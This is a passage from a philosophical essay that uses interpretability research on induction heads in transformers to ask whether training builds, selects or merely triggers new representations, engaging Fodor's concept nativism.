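In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with three layers and one head in each. An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so each network could form one in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The researchers varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. One weight controls how strongly the layer 2 head matches tokens against information from layer 1, and the other controls how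 strongly the layer 3 head matches them against information from layer 2.

As expected, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 formed if its own weights started out large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited when the matching weight in layer 2 started large, although it doesn't use that weight. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both weights to start large, although it uses only one of them.

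Muşat and colleagues suggest an explanation. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so progress towards one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same heads in a different way, so it interferes with both. A large weight in layer 3 may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by strengthening the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which competes with the one in layers 2 and 3.

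The starting weights did affect which circuit formed, as the selection hypothesis predicts. But the circuit with the best rough version at the start often wasn't the one that formed, because the outcome also depended on how the circuits affected each other during training. This fits more easily with the view that training builds the circuit, since each step in building something usually depends on what is already there.

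Muşat and colleagues also call the induction head in a two-layer model a "winning ticket". As in their earlier two-layer model, they needed to train only a few quantities, this time three for the induction circuit and one for memorised associations between tokens. But every network of this design has these quantities, whatever its random weights, because they follow from the architecture and the structure of the task. Finding them therefore doesn't show that the circuit was already present in a lucky set of initial weights.

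### Competition from memory

An induction circuit competes with other induction circuits and also with memorised associations about which token usually follows which. Researchers call this memorisation in-weights learning because the information is in the weights, not in the prompt. In the simplified setting that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the memorised associations develop first and then weaken the training signal for the induction circuit, because gradient descent makes only small changes where the predictions are already good.

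For example, a model that has memorised "Turing" after "Alan" gains little from copying "Turing" from earlier in the text. Copying helps only if the name is one that the model hasn't memorised, or if this text is about a different Alan, such as the mathematician Alan Baker. Muşat and colleagues proved that the share of the signal that remains is approximately

$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the proportion of cases with tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ is the proportion of the other cases in which something unusual follows. If $f_r$ is 0.1 and $f_v$ is 0.2, the induction circuit gets 28% of the signal it would get without the memorised associations. If the useful pair occurs several times in the text, the signal grows in proportion, as long as the text contains many other pairs.

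This again makes the text look like evidence, because the circuit develops in response to the cases that memory can't handle. But it also complicates the idea of evidence. The text supports the rule "copy what followed last time" equally well whether or not the network has memorised "Alan Turing", but the network responds to that support much less once it has.

### Heads that leave the circuit

Some heads leave the circuit after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports scores for every head in snapshots of three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction heads were present by about 6, 10 and 20 billion training tokens respectively, out of totals of 300 billion, 3 trillion and 5 trillion. Of all the heads that belonged to the circuit either at that point or at the end of training, only about a third belonged to it both times.

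OLMo only added heads, but Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest early ones. In Pythia, removing three such heads soon after the circuit formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training made no real difference, because by then they mostly attended to the start of the text.

In OLMoE, however, one of the best early heads switched from attending to the token after the earlier match to attending to the match itself. Its induction score collapsed, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so the study concludes that the score misses some heads that contribute to copying. Each model was trained only once and ended with only about 4–5% accuracy on this test, so the details could differ in another run.

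This turnover is hard for all three hypotheses to explain. If training selected the heads whose starting weights made them the best candidates, it is odd that it replaced them once they were working. A triggered capacity should follow its fixed course and then keep the same heads. The building hypothesis does a little better because it permits the change, since the loss rewards good predictions no matter which heads make them. But it gives no obvious reason for the change either, because the copying circuit already worked and the text still contained repetition.

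The study's figures suggest some decline in the ability, which the study describes as stable even though the heads change. If removing three heads soon after the circuit formed lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, its accuracy at that time must have been at least 10.2%, more than twice what it was at the end. The test uses random tokens, so the model may simply have become less likely to copy from text that doesn't look like language.

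### When the ability fades

The ability can disappear in smaller experiments. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight were of the same kind as the ninth. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the sequence or memorise it.

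To find out whether the network was using the sequence, the researchers tested it on sequences whose labels they had replaced at random with 0 or 1. Only a network that used the sequence could answer these correctly. Accuracy on them rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same setup missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, and this one ran for up to 50 million.

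The ability faded in networks of different depths, and also when token vectors from a language model replaced the images. Having more kinds of character to memorise slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

This is stronger evidence against triggering than the experiments on when the circuit forms. If the data had only triggered the ability, we wouldn't expect more of the same data to remove it. The result is also a problem for the view that training builds the circuit by responding to evidence, because every training sequence contained the right answer to copy, so the evidence for copying never weakened. Gradient descent moves towards whatever lowers the loss, even if that means losing a rule that still holds, and in this case something else lowered the loss further.

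Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a two-layer network replaced copying with a strategy that used what it had learned about which label belonged to which character. The network could use that knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence. To test this, they swapped the two labels in a sequence. Early in training, the network gave the label that the sequence paired with the character, as an induction head would. Later, it gave the label it had learned for that character in training.

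The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch and continued to attend to a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, however, previous-token heads began to attend to their own positions instead. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier snapshots, the network behaved much as it had at those earlier points. So the induction heads remained after the induction circuit had gone.

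### Help from a rival

The two methods competed for the first layer but shared the second, so Singh and colleagues asked whether the later method had helped the earlier one to form. They made copying from the sequence the only way to succeed by changing the pairing of characters and labels in every sequence. The network struggled for a long time to learn copying, even though no other method worked. It learned quickly when they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data and kept that layer frozen.

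That second layer came from a network that had once used copying, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They trained another network on sequences that always contained the correct label but never a matching character, so the other method worked and copying the matching character's label was impossible. They then moved second layers from different stages of this run into new networks, and trained those on sequences that only copying could solve. The new networks could learn copying when the second layer came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into the run. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

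These results are hard to explain with the selection hypothesis. If training picks the best of several candidates, adding a competitor should make each one less likely to be picked, but copying formed more easily when it had a competitor. The results are also hard to explain with a simple version of the building hypothesis, in which each part of the circuit is learned because it contributes to copying. The second layer learned half of the copying circuit from text that copying did not help the model predict.

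These sequences were no evidence for the copying rule, but they still prepared the network to learn it. This doesn't support triggering, even though in Fodor's terms it looks like getting part of the concept DOORKNOB from pickles, because the link is not arbitrary. Both methods need heads that find the right label and pass it on, so training on text that rewards one method also develops parts that the other can use. Fodor's contrast assumes that an experience either supports the content of what a learner acquires or has nothing to do with it, and this case fits neither description.

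Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a toy model like the one with three parts whose strengths multiply. Its two mechanisms share two of their three parts, and the first forms quickly because its third part takes less time to learn. The second slowly overtakes it because it can reach a slightly lower loss, and a penalty for having both then drives out the first. If both can reach the same loss, the faster one stays.

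This suggested a way to make copying last. In the original data, the matching character in the sequence was a different drawing, which made matching harder. When the researchers used the identical drawing, the network continued to copy to the end of training, and a 12-layer version showed no sign of decline. Real text often repeats tokens exactly, which may help explain why induction heads survive in language models. But the experiment suggests that the circuit's survival depends on how well competing mechanisms do, as well as on how well copying predicts the text.

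## Whether an induction head represents anything new

A network can gain a new mechanism without representing anything new. The copy command in a word processor reproduces whatever text the user selects but has no content of its own. If an induction head is like that, Fodor could accept that training builds it, because his claim was about concepts, not procedures.

The objection rests on a distinction that some of Fodor's critics accept. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, argues that people can learn new primitive concepts, but he also describes learning that adds no concept. Someone who learns to say "XOL" on seeing "WEV" has gained only a tendency for one representation to call up another. On his account, learning a concept requires becoming able to produce a new symbol that has content and can take part in indefinitely many thoughts.

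*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the comparison with a copy command. It describes models of 1.7 billion weights with a dedicated copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. So designers can build copying into a network, which then forms far fewer induction heads.

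We can't tell from a network with copying built in what happens inside one that has to learn it, including whether it represents intermediate results.

### The state between the two heads

In the standard circuit, the previous-token head gives position 2 of the sequence A B C A a state that means roughly "preceded by A". In reply to the objection, one can argue that copying works only because of this state, and that the state represents something.

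Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences that contained a repeated random segment. The model's copying improved abruptly at about step 2,000. Until then, the directions that the first head wrote to and those that the second head read from were about as unrelated as in a random network. They lined up when copying improved.

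Song and colleagues then looked for the same arrangement in language models such as GPT-2. They identified the 50 directions, out of 768, that GPT-2's induction heads mainly read from, and edited a quarter of the model's attention heads. Copying accuracy fell heavily when the edited heads could not use those directions, but only mildly when they could use only those directions. Swapping the matching matrices among the induction heads did little harm, while replacing them with matrices from randomly chosen other heads did a lot.

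Several heads therefore write and read in a common format. If the note were only a by-product of a single copy instruction, it would not need a common format, so this is good evidence that the note is a state in its own right. It is weaker evidence about what the note means, because the edits removed or kept the whole channel and never changed one note into another.

The reply also covers only circuits whose intermediate state means "preceded by A". GPT-2 has other circuits that use what Olsson and colleagues call "pointer arithmetic", where the intermediate state is the position of the first A instead. A head can therefore pass the behavioural test for induction without using a "preceded by A" state.

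### What a state must do to represent

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activity that correlates with the input a representation. Philosophers usually also require that the system use the information. Millière and Buckner's test for use is whether altering the state changes behaviour in a way that fits the state's content. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and that its function determines when it is.

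The note carries the information, and the experiments on GPT-2 show that copying depends on the channel that holds it. A wrong prediction isn't enough to show that the note misrepresents anything. When the model in an earlier example predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport", the note at "Folk" correctly recorded that "Newport" came before it. The article continued differently the second time. The note would misrepresent only if it recorded A as the preceding token at a position that in fact followed C.

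The trained circuit seems to meet Yetman's four conditions, none of which concerns error. He argues that success doesn't always require accuracy, since a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them. He cares instead that the state supports robust behaviour, which he contrasts with looking answers up, as in a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12.

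Song and colleagues in effect tested this difference by drawing the repeated segments from a fixed pool and varying its size. With fewer than about 740 segments, the models did not learn to copy new segments within 20,000 steps, although they could memorise the pool if it was small enough. With larger pools, they learned the general rule. The same architecture can therefore learn either something close to a look-up table or a circuit that copies segments it has never processed, and only the circuit gives us the kind of reason Yetman has for speaking of representation.

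Yetman deliberately leaves open whether such states are concepts. Even if the note is only a non-conceptual representation in Shea's sense, a nativist still has to explain where it came from. The natural explanation is that the network built it from parts it already had.

### Is "preceded by A" a compound?

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain why a network needs some such device. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara, a duck on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara on a duck. One remedy is to multiply one of the vectors by a matrix before adding. For a layer that adds information about the previous token, they write the result as

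$$t_i' = t_i + M\,t_{i-1}$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $M$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose each vector has four numbers, A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and $M$ moves the first two numbers into the last two places. In the sequence "A B", the vector at B becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). In "B A", the vector at A becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). If the previous token's vector were added without $M$, both would be (1, 1, 0, 0).

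On the nativist's reading of this formula, the note's content is PREVIOUS applied to A. The network had a vector for A from the start, and its designers gave it information about position, so the note is a compound of old materials, as FANCY DUCK is a compound of FANCY and DUCK. Wattenberg and Viégas lend this reading some support. They call the original vector for A and its transformed version "echoes", two vectors that correspond to one concept in different places. If concepts are counted this way, a network that acquires the notes for 50,000 tokens has acquired no new concepts.

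This answer assumes that a state is a compound whenever its content can be expressed in terms of contents available earlier. Fodor's standard was stricter. He and his allies held that a complex symbol has parts only if those parts are present and causally active whenever the symbol is present. He used this standard in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) to reject Paul Smolensky's proposal that the vectors in a neural network could encode the tree structures of a symbolic language.

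The note fails that standard. In the toy case, the vector at B after "A B" is (0, 1, 1, 0), which has a zero where A's own vector has its 1. It also contains no symbol for PREVIOUS, which exists only in the weights that choose the position and apply $M$. If the note has no parts, it is primitive, and the nativist has to say that it was innate. But nothing in the untrained network does its job. A nativist who wants to read the note as a compound therefore has to relax the rule that Fodor used against neural networks.

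Relaxing it is reasonable here because a single matrix produces the notes for all tokens, so a network that can record "preceded by A" can also record "preceded by B". This is the same regularity that led Fodor to believe in compounds. That leaves PREVIOUS as the only serious candidate for a new primitive.

An opponent of nativism can say that nothing in the network functioned as PREVIOUS before training. Muşat and colleagues write that B and the second A "initially have no shared information". Smeared keys, which build in a link to the preceding token, let a single layer do induction. If ordinary transformers already had PREVIOUS in the same sense, smeared keys would have made no difference.

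The opponent assumes that nothing means PREVIOUS until the system uses it that way. Applied strictly, this would make every representation in a trained network new, because nothing in a network with random weights makes sensible use of the vector for A either. Induction heads would then be nothing special. It is fairer to compare the network just before the phase change with the network just after. Before the change, a language model already uses the current token to guess the next one, so A is in use, but the network doesn't yet match tokens by what came before them.

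I would therefore grant the opponent that the use is new.

 

But the design already supplies the position information that lets a head look one step back. That information would work equally well for two steps or five, and the head learned to use only one of these distances. The small transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained even went through a stage of favouring every odd distance. This is closer to selecting one of several available options than to a child's acquiring DOG, where no one has laid out the options in advance, so PREVIOUS is a weak candidate for a new primitive.

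### Copying what it has never processed

The circuit's claim to novelty, if it has one, rests partly on how widely its rule applies. Song and colleagues trained their small model on repeated segments of 10 to 19 tokens, in which some tokens were much more common than others. The model still copied well when tested on 25-token segments in which all tokens were equally common. A one-layer model given the same training learned only which tokens were common.

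Larger models depend on their induction heads to predict unfamiliar sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial token sequences. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance-level prediction. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

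Song and colleagues found that models depend most on induction heads when prompts contain unfamiliar symbols. They removed 50 induction heads from several models and tested them on simple language tasks. Accuracy held up when the prompts used ordinary names and labels, but fell sharply when arbitrary symbols replaced them. On school arithmetic problems rewritten with symbols such as "@%" for names and objects, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights got 87% right. It got 10% without its top 250 induction heads and 76% without 250 random heads. The accuracy of Llama 3 of the same size hardly fell until more than 100 induction heads were removed. The researchers did not exclude function-vector heads from the removals, so some of the drop in accuracy may have another cause.

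If a head copies "@%" as readily as "Mary", its copying doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. That fits a copy instruction, and it makes the heads that respond to meaning more interesting.

### Heads that match by meaning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described two abstract heads, one for translation and one for matching categories. Both also passed the ordinary test on random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94. The category head put 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with the roughly 25% expected from uniform attention over lines drawn at random from four categories. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to the wrong category.

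Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, systematically searched four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights for heads that copy whole words. Their method relies on models often splitting a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time can supply only the next token, but a head that copies the whole word should also make the token after that more likely.

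To test this, they wrote a prompt with some random tokens, then a name of several tokens, then the same random tokens again, so that the name was due next. They recorded each head's output at that point and put it into a second prompt, in which the earlier passage was different and held nothing to copy. They then supplied the first token of the name and measured how much more likely the second had become:

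$$\text{score}=P(c_2\mid \text{head's output inserted})-P(c_2\mid \text{unchanged prompt})$$

They averaged this over 1,024 names and called the heads with high scores concept induction heads. With random tokens in place of names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so these heads don't simply carry the next few tokens, whatever they are.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", a token-copying head attends to the word's first token, "window", and a concept head attends to its last, "ane". Few heads ranked high on both kinds of copying.

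Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind in turn. The models had to continue lists of ten words with a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but not translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since both kinds of head can copy them. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear.

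Without its top 32 token heads, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a form of dyslexia that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot". *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports behaviour that fits the same division between a route for tokens and a route for meaning.

In their most informative experiment, they took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the first word, in Chinese. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language and kept the word. This is the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner's use condition requires, because altering the state changed the output as one would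 expect from its supposed content.

### New content or richer inputs?

Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations for heads that both copy random tokens and match by meaning. The heads may carry out a general operation, "find something similar and continue in the same way", of which exact copying is a special case. Or they may copy in the ordinary way, but from states that earlier layers have made more abstract, for instance by giving an English word and its French translation similar vectors.

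The concept heads fit the second explanation well. They attend to the ends of words, where earlier research found that models gather information about the whole word, so they seem to move a meaning that other parts of the network have put together. Feucht and colleagues also found heads that attend both to next tokens and to the ends of words, and suggest that these may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept.

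Training histories support the same conclusion, though only in one model. In OLMo 2, some of the strongest concept heads had scored high on token copying earlier in training, as if they had kept the operation and changed what they applied it to. Pythia showed no clear pattern of this kind. Still, most concept heads are distinct from token heads and attend to a different place, so training had to set their weights differently. They also need information about where a word ends, which a head that copies single tokens doesn't.

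The same structure can carry more abstract things than words. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave a model sums with answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, to see whether it would answer 7 to 3 + 3. They found a mechanism that resembles an induction head but passes on the function "add one" instead of a token, with several heads each supplying part of the function. The model also used this mechanism for addition in base 8. A model that can already add presumably had "add one" available, so the novelty lies in using an induction-like mechanism to pass on that function.

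Plain induction can also produce results that look abstract. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models long lists of words produced by a random walk on a network of points, and found that the models' internal vectors came to mirror the network's layout. They took this as a sign that models can reshape their representations to fit meanings given in the prompt. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that ordinary induction circuits are enough to explain both the models' performance and the layout. A previous-token head could contribute, since it adds a trace of the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour.

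Matching by meaning adds little to the case that induction heads bring new content into a network, because any new content comes mostly from the layers that form word meanings. The heads apply much the same operation to it as they do when matching identical tokens.

### A rule for any token is not a variable

The induction rule (after A B … A, predict B) holds for any tokens because the same weights apply to every token. The circuit has no variables like those in algebra, since nothing in it stands for A in general. The earlier attention head writes a vector encoding the particular token, transformed by a matrix, and the match depends on how similar that vector is to one computed from the current token.

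An induction head can't complete "dog cat dog, pen cup pen, sun map" with "sun", because "map" has not occurred before and so has no successor to copy. The model has to treat "dog", "pen" and "sun" as filling the same role. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports circuits that do this in three stages. Heads in early layers turn tokens into abstract variables according to the relations between them, "symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and later heads look up the word that fills the predicted variable. The representation of a variable is the same whichever word fills it. Feucht and colleagues identify these symbolic induction heads with function-vector heads.

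Full variable binding requires still more, because a variable's value may itself be another variable. A program might set a = 7, b = a and c = b, and the network must then give the value of c. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on such programs. The transformer first guessed numbers at random, then favoured values assigned early in the program, and finally learned to follow the chain of assignments, using the residual stream as addressable memory. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network that could do this sort of thing would merely implement a classical symbolic system. Millière and Buckner say this is still debated for transformers that bind variables. The question does not arise in the same form for the induction circuit, which copies tokens without binding them to anything.
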